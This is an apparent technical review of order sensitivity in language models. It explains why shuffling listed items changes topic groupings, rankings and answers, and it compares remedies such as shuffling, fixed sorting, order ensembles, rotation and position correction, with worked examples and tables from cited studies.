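Order effects in grouping are older than language models. Some early clustering programs process items one at a time and compare each with the groups formed so far, as TopicGPT does, and their results depend on which items come first. In *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (2016) cite Langley's definition, by which a learning program has an order effect if it builds different structures from the same data in different orders. They apply this idea to LDA, which describes each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together.

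In one study, researchers ran the topic model LDA twice on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, putting the posts in a different random order each time and keeping the other settings the same. Each run produced 40 topics. They matched each topic in the first run to the topic in the second run that shared the most of its nine top words. Only three topics shared all nine words with their closest match, and another three shared only two. In the study's table, 21 topics shared at most five words with their closest match, although the text gives the number as 25.

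The experiment did not isolate the effect of order. LDA starts from random values and draws random samples as it runs, so two runs can differ even with identical input. When Pham and colleagues ran LDA ten times with the same settings, the average ARI between runs was only 0.55. Chance could therefore explain much of what Agrawal and colleagues call order effects in LDA. TopicGPT, by contrast, changed little when rerun on identical input but much more when the input was shuffled, so a rerun would miss most of its instability, though it would reveal most of LDA's.

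Agrawal and colleagues reduced the problem by having a search program adjust LDA's settings, including the number of topics, until runs on shuffled data agreed more often. The search made LDA three to five times slower. The best settings differed between datasets, so a user would have to repeat the search for each new collection of texts.

### Few tests of whole structures

Controlled tests that reorder the input and compare entire category systems seem to be rare. One of the closest is a robustness check in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of the preferences that models express. Gemini 3 Pro had sorted a list of 200 cities into 19 categories. The researchers shuffled the list five times and had a model sort the cities again each time. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the new and original categories was between 0.50 and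 0.65, which the study describes as robust.

That seems generous. If the 19 categories were of equal size, an ARI of 0.50 would mean that 48% of the city pairs that originally shared a category no longer did after the shuffle. At 0.65, the share would be 33%. The broad themes probably survived, but many cities would have changed neighbors. The figures compare each shuffled run with the original categories, not with a rerun on the unchanged list, so they don't separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. The categories also form a single level rather than a hierarchy.

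There is less evidence on hierarchies with several levels. TopicGPT has a version that writes subtopics, but its stability test covered only the flat list, and Pham and colleagues leave a rigorous evaluation of the hierarchical version to future work. Lower levels may be less stable. When Nakashima and colleagues had three models file the same items under generated taxonomies, the models tended to agree less at deeper levels. On a four-level taxonomy from TnT-LLM, agreement fell from 0.47 at the top to 0.37 at the bottom. A change of order is more likely to move an item between categories when the boundary between them is unclear.

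Cost partly explains the lack of tests. Nakashima and colleagues limited their reruns to the cheapest dataset because five runs of the full experiment would have cost about $2,300. On the four-level dataset, TnT-LLM cost an average of $37 and took almost two hours per taxonomy. A test with five runs on one order and five on different orders would cost about $365 and take 19 hours for one dataset and model. But the same test would cost about $12 with CLIMB, so cost can't be the whole explanation.

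None of these studies tests ordered lists, such as a ranking of priorities, or summaries of several documents. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Frohmann and colleagues found that shuffling the documents changed which ones scored above a threshold, and a ranked list built from such scores could change in the same way. In the Facet-Probe audit, answers about mixed text and images, most of them a paragraph long, changed in meaning about half the time. A summary of ten reports is longer and leaves more room for choice, so nearly all summaries would probably change, and counting them would reveal little. A more useful test would split each summary into claims and check whether fewer claims survive a reordering of the reports than survive a plain rerun.

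## Why the same items in another order give another output

Researchers have proposed four main causes of order sensitivity, which can act together: the causal mask, the model's position information, habits learned from training text, and the influence of an output's first words on the rest. Because of the mask and the position information, reordering a list always changes the numbers inside the model. Whether the answer also changes depends on how close the model's scores for the competing answers were.

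### The causal mask

If a prompt lists the categories AID, THREATEN and PROTEST in that order, and each name is one token, a model with a causal mask computes its representation of AID without using the other two. Its representation of THREATEN draws on AID, and its representation of PROTEST draws on both. If AID and PROTEST trade places, the model computes PROTEST without the other two and AID with both. Its representation of THREATEN also changes, because it now draws on PROTEST instead of AID. The answer depends on these representations, so the swap can change it.

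The effect of the mask builds up with each layer. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, and nothing else in the network matters. After one layer, the representation in third place is an equal mix of the three items. The second layer mixes the results of the first, which all contain the first item. The table shows how much each item contributes to the representation in third place.

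| Layers | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for networks made only of attention layers. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. Letting each token use only a fixed number of earlier tokens slows this process but doesn't stop it.

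The theorem shows that the mask affects early and late tokens differently even in a model without position information. It doesn't predict that a model will choose the first category, because the first token in a real prompt usually belongs to the instructions, which stay in place when someone shuffles the list.

An older comparison suggests that the mask matters in full-size models. In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared causal models with models in which every prompt token can use every other. For each test question, they put ten worked examples in the prompt in 20 random orders and took the majority answer. They then counted the questions that the majority answer got right but the model got wrong in at least one order.

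| Model | How it reads the prompt | Sentiment, five labels (SST-5) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | both directions | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | both directions | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | both directions | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 7B | causal mask | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 13B | causal mask | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | causal mask | 44.9% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | causal mask | 54.1% | 18.3% |

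The team also moved one example through the list, keeping the others in the same relative order, and compared the model's final representations of one of its tokens. In Flan-T5-XL, the similarity between the representations at any two positions was typically above 0.90. In Llama 7B, it fell as low as 0.553, and the representation differed most when the example came first and its representation could not depend on the others.

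The models compared also differ in training data, size and handling of position, so Xiang and colleagues present the mask's role as a hypothesis. They could not switch the mask off in a trained causal model, because the model would perform much worse without extensive retraining. The most stable model in the table, Flan-T5-XXL, was also the least accurate on the sentiment task, with 36.4% of its majority answers correct. A model can look stable because it gives a few labels too often.

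The mask cannot be the only cause, since the models without one on the prompt still failed in some orders on 7% to 19% of these questions. It also doesn't explain why models with the same kind of mask differ so much. In the Facet-Probe audit, Paruchuri and colleagues found that the average flip rate in the Qwen3.5-VL family was 62% at 0.8 billion parameters and 31% at 27 billion.

### Why a causal model cannot sort the list as it reads

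One way to ignore the order of a list is to sort it first, for example alphabetically. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) asked whether a causal model can do this internally. Their task is easier than sorting, because the model receives both the scrambled list and a description of how it was scrambled, and only has to undo the scrambling.

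Suppose the list is C, A, B and the standard order is A, B, C. The first position has to end up holding A, which starts in second place. The causal mask prevents the first position from depending on anything that comes later, so A cannot get there. Any rearrangement that changes the list moves at least one item to an earlier position, so it meets the same obstacle. The team proved that extra layers do not help.

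The proof also gives two ways around the problem. Two layers are enough if the mask is removed. In an experiment with a simplified network, removing it raised accuracy from the level of random guessing to nearly perfect. Two layers are also enough with the mask if the prompt ends with some blank "scratch tokens", because the network can write the sorted list there. Alur and colleagues conjecture that written reasoning may help language models partly for this reason.

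The result doesn't prove that language models must be order-sensitive. The simplified network has only attention layers, and sorting the items is only one way to achieve order invariance. A deployed model also writes its answer after the list, where each new token can use all the items. The theorem rules out sorting the list in place, so any sorting has to happen in the tokens that follow.

### Position information and the ends of the prompt

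Most language models encode the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score between token i and an earlier token j by m(i − j), where m is a fixed number, so tokens farther back get less weight. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to its position, which has a similar but much weaker effect. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) describes the resulting bias toward recent tokens and an opposite tendency, the attention sink, in which the first tokens get disproportionate attention regardless of their meaning.

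Wu and colleagues worked out how the mask and the distance penalty combine. In their simplified network with ALiBi, the most influential token is about

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

places back, where t is the depth of the network. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 3 places back at t = 2 and about 12 places back at t = 8. Depth therefore favors early tokens, and a stronger penalty favors recent ones.

Residual connections, a third part of the design, also favor recent tokens. Each layer adds its result to the representation it received instead of replacing it, so each token keeps part of its own content. In the three-item example, suppose half of each new representation comes from attention and half from the old one.

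| Layers | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 3 | 45% | 25% | 30% |

After two or three layers, the middle item contributes least. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) built a theory around this balance that allows each layer a different mix of old and new. They predicted how much each token influences the output and compared the predictions with measurements on trained models, made for example by blanking out a token. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average gap between prediction and measurement was 0.09. The gap was 0.62 for an account without residual connections, like the one Wu and colleagues used for their theorem. The predicted profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle.

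Models can lose much of their accuracy when the information they need is in the middle of a long prompt. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on mathematics and science questions surrounded by filler text. When the question moved from the end to the middle of a 64,000-token prompt filled with solved problems, the accuracy of MiMo-v2-Flash dropped by 88 points, to 8%. Four newer models showed smaller drops. Much of the loss seems to come from failing to find the relevant passage. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), models that retrieved the information they needed reasoned about it almost equally well wherever it had been, and the drop in the middle appeared mainly when retrieval failed.

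These accounts explain why models, on average, use information in some parts of a prompt better than in others. They explain less well why order matters in a list of four short options, where the distances are tiny, or why a model changes its answer to one question and not to the next. Chu and colleagues point out that the weakness in the middle doesn't appear in every test.

### Habits learned from training text

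Writers often put the most important item first. News reports lead with the main facts, and people who list reasons tend to start with the strongest. A model trained on such text could learn to give early items more weight. *The Canonical Order Problem* offers a similar explanation for why models list the months in the familiar order.

Wu and colleagues tested the general idea on small networks, where they could control the training data. Each input contained eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. To test for position bias, they put the same item in two places with different labels. They measured the network's accuracy with one label counted as correct, then with the other. A network with no position preference would be equally accurate in both cases.

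When the matching item was equally likely to appear anywhere in the list during training, the networks still favored early positions, and more so with more layers. Distance encodings reduced this bias. When the match was always first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favor both ends and did worst in the middle, while a network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favor only the start. The U-shaped pattern did not appear with balanced training data or with the other kinds of imbalance tested.

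The design of the network therefore produced a preference for early items by itself, but the U-shape also needed a particular kind of training data. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead attribute the U-shape to the design. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Herasimchyk and colleagues took their attention weights from models already trained on real text, so the weights reflect any habits learned from that text. Their theory describes how trained models spread influence, but it cannot show how much of the pattern would exist without training.

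This cause is harder to test in a large model because nobody can easily balance trillions of words of ordinary text. Developers can balance the later, smaller training sets, but the decision models that Liu and colleagues trained with correct answers spread evenly across positions were still order-sensitive.

### Commitment to what is already written

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is a product. Chu and colleagues write it as

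P(y | q_π) = P(y_1 | q_π) × P(y_2 | y_1, q_π) × … × P(y_L | y_1, …, y_(L−1), q_π)

where q_π is the prompt with the items in order π and y_1 to y_L are the tokens of the output. The order of the items affects every factor. Every factor after the first also depends on what the model has already written, so a change in an early token can alter the rest.

Suppose a model builds a hierarchy from interview passages about rent, wages, debts and illness. With the passages in one order, it gives "Money" a probability of 0.52 as the first top-level category and "Work" 0.48. In another order, the probabilities are reversed. Under greedy decoding, the first order leads to Money, which can hold rent, wages and debts. The second leads to Work, which suits wages but not rent, so the model has to add a category for housing and place the debts somewhere. A shift of four percentage points therefore produces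 a different tree, whereas in a multiple-choice question it would change only one answer. Small numerical differences had a similar effect in the repeated requests about Richard Feynman, where the texts were identical at first and then diverged.

*ClusterFusion* comes closest to testing whether a model grouping texts commits to the first topics it writes. In that paper, GPT-4o made fewer errors when it received the correct topics than when it wrote its own. This doesn't show that the first topics shaped the later ones. The model may also have understood the texts differently in each order before it wrote anything.

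Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on groups of data points and extracted the attention weights between the points. They found that the second point always gave very high attention to the first, even if the two were not similar, because the causal mask left it no other point to attend to. They had to correct for this unevenness before they could use the weights to group the points.

After the correction, a standard clustering program that used only these weights grouped 85% of the points correctly, compared with 74% when the model wrote the group numbers itself. The 85% comes from the best layer, so it is an optimistic figure. The attention between data points showed clear groups, while the attention from the written numbers to the data did not. The model's reading of the data thus contained information about the groups that its answer did not use. Wang and colleagues think the model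 was not trained for writing group labels, since explicit grouping tasks are probably rare in its training text. Their result therefore places part of the problem in the writing stage but doesn't show that early labels caused errors in later ones.

Commitment, a model's tendency to follow its own earlier output, cannot explain all order sensitivity. Many decision models are very sensitive to order even though they write no text, and a model that answers in one token has no earlier output to follow. Commitment can only add to the other causes, and it should add most when the output is long.

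### Five documents in 120 orders

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how an order effect develops inside a model. They gave two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, questions along with the five best search results for each, in all 120 possible orders. For each order, they recorded the model's internal state in every layer at the last token of the prompt, just before it began to answer.

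In the early layers, the states for different orders were mixed, with no clear link to the final answer. They began to separate in the middle layers, and in the deeper layers, orders that led to the same answer formed clear groups. To measure this, the team sorted the states into groups, had the model answer from the most typical state in each group, and checked how well that answer matched those from the other orders in the group. The match rose from 69.3 out of 100 in layer 8 to 83.9 in layer 32 for Llama, and from 77.9 in layer 8 to 87.6 in layer 36 for Qwen.

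Part of this pattern is unavoidable. A model computes its next token from the last layer, so orders that lead to different first words must have different states in that layer. The formula for choosing the number of groups also never gives fewer than two, so finding two groups is not evidence of an order effect. The informative finding is that the divergence begins in the middle layers, after the model has processed the differences in order, and grows from there. Because it begins before the model writes a word, commitment to earlier output cannot be the cause.

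In the same study, the team also kept the document containing the answer in one place and rearranged the other four, to separate the effect of that document's position from the effect of the others' order. The table gives the share of 1,000 questions on which the rearrangement led Llama to a wrong answer.

| Place of the document with the answer | Share with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50.8% |
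| 2nd | 71.4% |
| 3rd | 81.9% |
| 4th | 85.5% |
| 5th | 84.4% |

The model did best when the useful document came first, which is a position effect. Even then, rearranging the other four documents was linked to wrong answers on half of the questions. The figures count wrong answers rather than changed ones, so they may include questions the model would miss in any order. The prompts were under 1,000 tokens, so the difficulty models have with the middle of very long texts is unlikely to explain the results.

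### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning could reduce order effects or increase them. When a model writes out the items, it adds tokens after the list, where it can use every item, much like the scratch tokens in the proof by Alur and colleagues. But the first lines of the reasoning also influence the rest, so a model that starts with the first option may commit to an answer before it reaches the last.

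Some evidence suggests that more reasoning helps. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models answered questions about several documents, and their performance varied less with the position of the relevant document than that of other models. In the Facet-Probe audit, a higher reasoning limit helped Gemini-Pro on hard medical questions but not on easier ones.

Other results suggest the opposite. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates models' attitudes to risk and their position bias from their choices, with a bias of 0 meaning no preference for any position. Four small models made the choices once with an instruction to explain their reasoning first and once without it.

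| Model | Position bias without reasoning | Position bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The bias grew in all four models and changed direction in Qwen. The study suggests that the written reasoning may justify a choice the model was already inclined to make, or set a direction that the model then follows. Reasoning also generally made the choices less random, which may have enlarged the estimates of bias, but that alone could not have reversed Qwen's bias.

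Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were still susceptible to position bias when they judged other models' answers. In Hanna and Feng's test, reasoning removed most of Llama's general position bias but few of its flips.

In *The First Impression Problem* (2026), Dang, Li and colleagues report evidence that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, often without writing it down. When later reasoning conflicts with the guess, the models tend to go over the problem repeatedly. The team used two interventions to test whether the guess causes this behavior. They studied wasted reasoning, not list order, but if the order of items affects the first guess, it might also affect the reasoning that follows.

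The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. A model can answer a question about documents by searching them carefully, and it can record that search in its written reasoning. A choice that depends on one's attitude to risk has no correct answer to check the reasoning against. The studies also tested different kinds of models. One used models trained to reason, and the other asked small models to explain themselves. If the type of task explains the disagreement, longer reasoning reduces order sensitivity less reliably for category systems, where several results are defensible, than for factual questions.

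### Long prompts, short lists and close decisions

The mask, position encodings and habits learned in training would all lead a model to favor certain positions in general. If these were the only causes of order sensitivity, the model would favor the same positions from one question to the next. The evidence for such a preference is strong in long prompts, as MiMo's 88-point drop shows, and in the *Stable-RAG* table, where results were much better when the document with the answer came first.

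With short lists and capable models, most of the effect of order appears to depend on the specific question. Correcting for the average advantage of each position did not help the decision models that Liu and colleagues trained. In Hanna and Feng's test, Llama's answers still changed with the order after its position bias had disappeared. The models in *Stable-RAG* also made different errors when the key document stayed in the same position, so the order of the less useful documents must have mattered.

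Reordering the items changes the answer only if it shifts the scores enough to erase the best item's lead. *Judging the Judges* (2025) studied models that compare two answers and found that position bias varied considerably between judges and between tasks. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers and only weakly on prompt length. This would be expected if small shifts mostly decide close cases.

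Paruchuri and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of effect with a statistical model. For each question i, the log-odds of a correct answer are

α_i (θ_m − β_i − δ − γ_i)

where θ_m is the ability of the model, β_i is the difficulty of the question and α_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The term δ is an effect shared by the questions in a dataset, and γ_i is a random effect that each order has on one question. A large spread in γ_i means that order affects each question in its own way.

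The team acknowledges a limit to this separation. The shared term δ is tied to the shuffle's number, from one to six, but each question had its own random shuffles. The third shuffle might put the correct answer first on one question and last on another. The shared term therefore cannot show whether models favor the first position, and any such preference would end up partly in the question-specific term.

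### Causes that researchers have tested by changing them

Experiments that change one thing and hold the rest constant give stronger evidence of cause than comparisons between two models, which differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Most of these experiments used very small networks.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | Type of model | Tested on groupings or hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
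| Causal mask | Removed it (Alur and colleagues, Wu and colleagues) | Small attention-only networks | No |
| Position information | Used different encodings or none (Wu and colleagues) | Small networks | No |
| Habits from training text | Moved the matching item during training (Wu and colleagues) | Small networks | No |
| Commitment | Supplied the finished topics (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Qwen3 | Single-level topics only |

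The nearest equivalent for full-size models is a design such as *Set-LLM*, which removes the ordinary mask and position information from the listed items. Its answers don't depend on the order of the options, which shows that order sensitivity requires these two features. This result doesn't show which feature matters more, or why reordering changes the answer to one question and not another.

All four causes are plausible for hierarchies, but no one has isolated any of them. The mask and position information apply to any prompt, so shuffling the documents certainly changes a model's representations. It is unclear how much of the difference between two trees comes from these changes and how much from the first categories the model happened to write.

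An experiment could test whether order changes the hierarchy mainly because the model commits to its top-level categories or because of how it reads the documents. A tester would shuffle the documents several times, let the model build a hierarchy from each order, and then repeat the test with the same top-level categories written into the prompt. If commitment causes most of the differences, the subcategories should agree much better once the top level is fixed. If they still differ about as much, and by more than they do in repeated runs on one order, the cause is mainly how the model reads the documents.

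## Shuffling, sorting, voting and correcting for position

People who use a model through a company's service can choose the order of the list, ask the same question several times and adjust the answers afterwards, but they can't remove the model's causal mask or change its position information. Prompting the model to give every item equal weight did little in the counting test, so the remedies here change the list or the number of calls.

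### Shuffling the list for each item

Suppose 1,000 news reports each fit the categories PROTEST and THREATEN equally well, and a model picks whichever is listed first 80% of the time. With PROTEST always first, the model labels about 800 reports PROTEST and 200 THREATEN. If the software shuffles the list for every report, PROTEST comes first about half the time, and each category gets about 500 reports.

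Shuffling makes single labels less repeatable, though. If the model samples a new answer on every call, two runs with the fixed order agree on a report with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. With a fresh shuffle in each run, each label has a 50% chance, so the runs agree only 50% of the time. The software can avoid this loss by shuffling once per report and reusing that order in later runs, for example by computing the shuffle from the report's ID number.

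| Order of the list | PROTEST | THREATEN | Agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every report | 800 | 200 | 68% |
| New shuffle for every report in every run | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| One shuffle per report, reused in every run | 500 | 500 | 68% |

Shuffling corrects the totals but not individual decisions. In all three rows, each report still has an 80% chance of being assigned whichever category was listed first.

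The totals also come out right here only because both categories fit equally well. Suppose instead that 900 reports are really about protests and 100 about threats, and that the model puts every fifth report in the first category regardless of its text. Shuffling gives 820 PROTEST and 180 THREATEN, because half of those 200 reports go to each category. A fixed list with PROTEST first gives 920 and 80, which is closer to the truth by luck. With THREATEN first, it gives 720 and 280.

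Shuffling needs no extra calls, but it can increase the computation per call. Many servers cache their computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin with the same tokens. According to the *AnyJev Technical Report*, such a cache avoids most of the computation of asking one question under many orders, because the prompts are identical up to the list. By contrast, an assignment step usually has one long codebook and thousands of short passages. If the codebook comes first and never changes, the server can process it once, but a new shuffle for every passage forces the server to process the list again. Preparing eight shuffled codebooks and giving each passage one at random would avoid most of this repeated computation.

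### Putting the list in a fixed order

The software can instead sort the list by a rule that ignores the order the items arrived in. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, calls such a rule an invariant ordering operator and gives two examples. One sorts the options alphabetically, which requires no extra model calls. The other asks the model about each option separately and sorts by how strongly it answers yes, which requires one call per option. Either way, the model receives the same prompt for the same set of options, so a model without random variation always returns the same answer.

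*RoToR* (2025) also uses one global order, such as alphabetical, for texts whose order carries no information. It argues that recomputing the order for each query from the model's own attention scores takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable.

A fixed order hides position bias without removing it. If the model favors categories near the top, an alphabetical list inflates the totals for AGREE and AID, and any other fixed order would inflate the totals for whichever categories came first. Shuffling the input won't reveal the bias, because the software re-sorts the list before the model sees it, so the tester has to shuffle after the sorting step. Renaming a category can also move it within the list and change labels that have nothing to do with the new name.

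In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose among a few leading options in a single call. With the options in arrival order, accuracy was 68.3%, and shuffling changed 15.8% of the answers. When the option that the model had scored highest on its own always came first, shuffling changed no answers, but accuracy fell to 67.3%. The team thinks this happened because the models' position bias then always favored that option.

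Sorting texts by similarity can improve how a model groups them, as it did for GPT-4o in the ClusterFusion tests. Those tests sorted the texts by their similarity to the first one, so the result still depends on which text comes first. A pipeline that needs repeatable groups also needs a rule for choosing that text.

### Asking under several orders

An order ensemble runs the same question with the items in several orders and combines the answers. If the service returns probabilities, the software can average them. Otherwise it takes a majority vote.

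For the reports that fit both PROTEST and THREATEN, the model scores PROTEST 0.8 and THREATEN 0.2 when the categories are listed in one order, and the scores swap when the order is reversed. Averaging the two runs removes the bias but leaves both labels at 0.5, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. If it picks the alphabetically first category, all 1,000 reports will be labeled PROTEST, so it is better to record both labels or pass the reports to a person.

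Liu and colleagues tested ensembles on their 1.7-billion-parameter decision model, repeating each ensemble several times with newly drawn orders. For worst-case accuracy, a question is correct only if every repeat was right. The accuracy drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy. The first three result columns are averages over seven datasets, and the last is the median response time on one graphics card for questions with 151 options.

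| Random orders per question | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Pairwise flip rate | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 12.7% | 41 ms |
| 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 points | 8.8% | 81 ms |
| 4 | 68.5% | 5.0 points | 6.5% | 135 ms |
| 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 4.7% | 268 ms |

Each doubling of the number of orders cut the drop by about 30%. This is close to the effect of averaging independent random errors, where the average error shrinks with the square root of the number averaged. If the trend continued, reducing the drop to 1 point would take about 100 orders per question. Longer lists are harder to stabilize. On the MASSIVE dataset, eight orders left a drop of 0.1 points with 4 options and 2.8 points with 60.

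With 151 options and eight orders, voting did almost as well as averaging, with a drop of 3.7 points compared with 3.3. Neither method raises average accuracy much, and there may be little to gain. In the Facet-Probe audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, a single call was right 62.9% of the time, and choosing the best of six orders with hindsight would have raised that to only 67.4%.

Unlike a shuffle, an ensemble improves individual decisions because it reduces the effect of order on each question. It requires extra calls, which may not be practical for every item.

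### Rotating the list

Rotation is a more systematic ensemble that asks the question in each of the cyclic orders of a Latin square. The *AnyJev Technical Report* tests this method on eleven open models and two tasks with 20 options each. Without rotation, reversing the list changed 32.8% of the answers on banking requests and 33.4% on newsgroup posts. With rotation, it changed 13.8% and 18.3%. Accuracy rose for all eleven models on both tasks, by an average of 7.2 points on banking requests and 5.9 on newsgroup posts. In a task with only two options, rotation covers every possible order, and the share of answers changed by reversing the list fell from 18.0% to zero.

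If each position only added a fixed amount to an option's score, the averaging would cancel it and reversing the list would change nothing. The remaining flips on the 20-option tasks must therefore have another cause, such as which options are next to each other.

Liu and colleagues compared rotation with random orders and found that rotation did better on short lists and worse on longer ones.

| Dataset | Options | Drop with rotation | Drop with random orders |
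|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 2.5 points (4 calls) | 4.3 points (4 calls) |
| ARC | 4 | 1.4 points (4 calls) | 2.2 points (4 calls) |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | 8.7 points (10 calls) | 7.8 points (8 calls) |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 10 | 5.8 points (10 calls) | 4.4 points (8 calls) |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 3.9 points (60 calls) | 2.8 points (8 calls) |

On MASSIVE, rotation used 60 calls per question and still did worse than eight shuffles. Liu and colleagues think this is because rotation keeps the options in the same relative order. Averaging over more rotations therefore doesn't remove an advantage that an option gets from its neighbors. Random shuffling changes each option's neighbors, so their effects partly cancel.

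Suppose an option's position and its neighbors each typically shift its score by 1. Rotation removes the position shift but leaves nearly all of the neighbor shift, so the remaining error is about 1. Averaging over eight random orders shrinks each shift to about 0.35, for a combined error of about 0.5. If only position mattered, rotation would be better because it would leave no error.

Rotating a list also covers few of its possible orders. Ten options have 9! = 362,880 different sets of rotations, and the options' original order determines which set the model receives. The *AnyJev Technical Report* suggests, but does not test, sorting the options before rotating them so that the set is always the same.

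Zhang goes further with IJev, which starts from a sorted list, averages over the rotations, sorts the options by the result and rotates again, usually for 20 rounds. The final answer is the average over all rounds. On five small open models and five benchmarks, shuffling the input changed none of the answers. With the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 54.4% for one set of rotations. Most of the stability comes from the sorted start, since any fixed procedure that always begins with the same list gives the same result. The extra rounds mainly made the model's confidence match its accuracy better, and they raise the number of calls for a question with 20 options from 20 to 400.

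AnyJev can reduce the number of calls rotation needs by keeping a running average and stopping once the leading option is far enough ahead. For one model, this took on average 10.6 of 18 rotations on one task and 9.0 of 20 on another, and the report says at most 0.8% of answers changed. For a second model, the method could not guarantee that fewer than 1% would change.

### Combining rankings

A majority vote doesn't work well when the output is a ranking, because 20 rankings of ten items may all be different. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed permutation self-consistency instead. The software shuffles the list, asks the model to rank it, and repeats this 20 times. It then looks for the ranking that disagrees with the 20 results on the fewest pairs of items.

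For example, suppose three shuffles produce the rankings B C A, B A C and C B A. B C A matches the first and disagrees with each of the others on one pair, for a total of two disagreements. B A C and C B A each have a total of three, and the other possible rankings have higher totals, so the method returns B C A. Finding the best ranking becomes very hard as lists grow, but fast algorithms exist.

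Tang and colleagues tested the method on three sorting tasks with 100 problems each. The models had to sort ten arithmetic expressions by value, put ten words in alphabetical order, or unscramble the sentences of a school mathematics problem. The scores measure agreement with the correct order, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In each cell, the first figure is the median score of 20 single runs and the second is the score of the combined ranking.

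| Task | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 34.7 → 52.9 | 64.0 → 75.2 | 83.5 → 89.6 |
| Words | 55.3 → 74.2 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 89.9 → 92.0 |
| Sentences | 46.7 → 65.3 | 82.1 → 88.4 | 88.4 → 90.5 |

The combined ranking beat the best of the 20 single runs by 1% to 12%. Weaker models gained most. Five shuffles gave, on average, 67% of the improvement that 20 did. Sampling at a higher temperature, which also produces varied answers, did not help.

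On search results, the method improved rankings in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. When GPT-4 ranked 20 passages in one prompt, its nDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 60.9 to 64.9 on one dataset and from 57.8 to 62.5 on the other. RankVicuna, trained on shuffled lists, improved little and sometimes got slightly worse.

These scores measure how good the rankings are, not how often another 20 shuffles would give the same ranking, which is what matters for order sensitivity. The models are also old. The closest recent test, by Liu and colleagues, applies the same idea to choosing a single option. Their results suggest that 20 shuffles would greatly reduce order sensitivity without removing it.

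Software could extend the idea to groupings by grouping the same texts in several orders and keeping the grouping that has the highest average ARI with the others. Topic lists are harder to combine because two runs may use different names for the same topic or draw the boundaries between topics differently.

### Dividing out a preference for positions

An ensemble requires extra calls on every question. A position correction instead estimates the model's general preference for each position once and removes it from all the answers. The best-known version is PriDe, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). They tested 20 models and traced most of the bias to the option labels, because models tended to choose certain letters, such as A, whatever the option said.

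PriDe takes a small sample of questions and asks each one with its options in several orders. Every option appears in every position, so the effect of the content averages out, leaving the model's preference for each position. For the other questions, PriDe divides the model's probability for each position by this preference and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the following example, the correction changes the answer from the first option to the third.

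| Place | Model's probability | General preference | Ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35% | 40% | 0.875 | 21% |
| 2nd | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 24% |
| 3rd | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 30% |
| 4th | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 24% |

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, PriDe, adapted to correct for an option's position instead of its letter, widened the accuracy drop from 10.4 to 12.5 points. This kind of correction can't remove question-specific effects, and its estimate of position preferences was probably also noisy. The drop widened mainly in the three datasets with few test questions and many options. On CLINC150, the method had to estimate preferences for 151 positions from ten questions, a 5% sample of 200, and the drop rose from 10.7 to 16.9 points.

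The correction adds few calls only when the list is short. With four options and a 5% sample, it adds 15% to the number of calls. With 151 options, it averages 8.5 calls per question, more than the eight-order ensemble that reduced the drop on the same dataset to 3.3 points.

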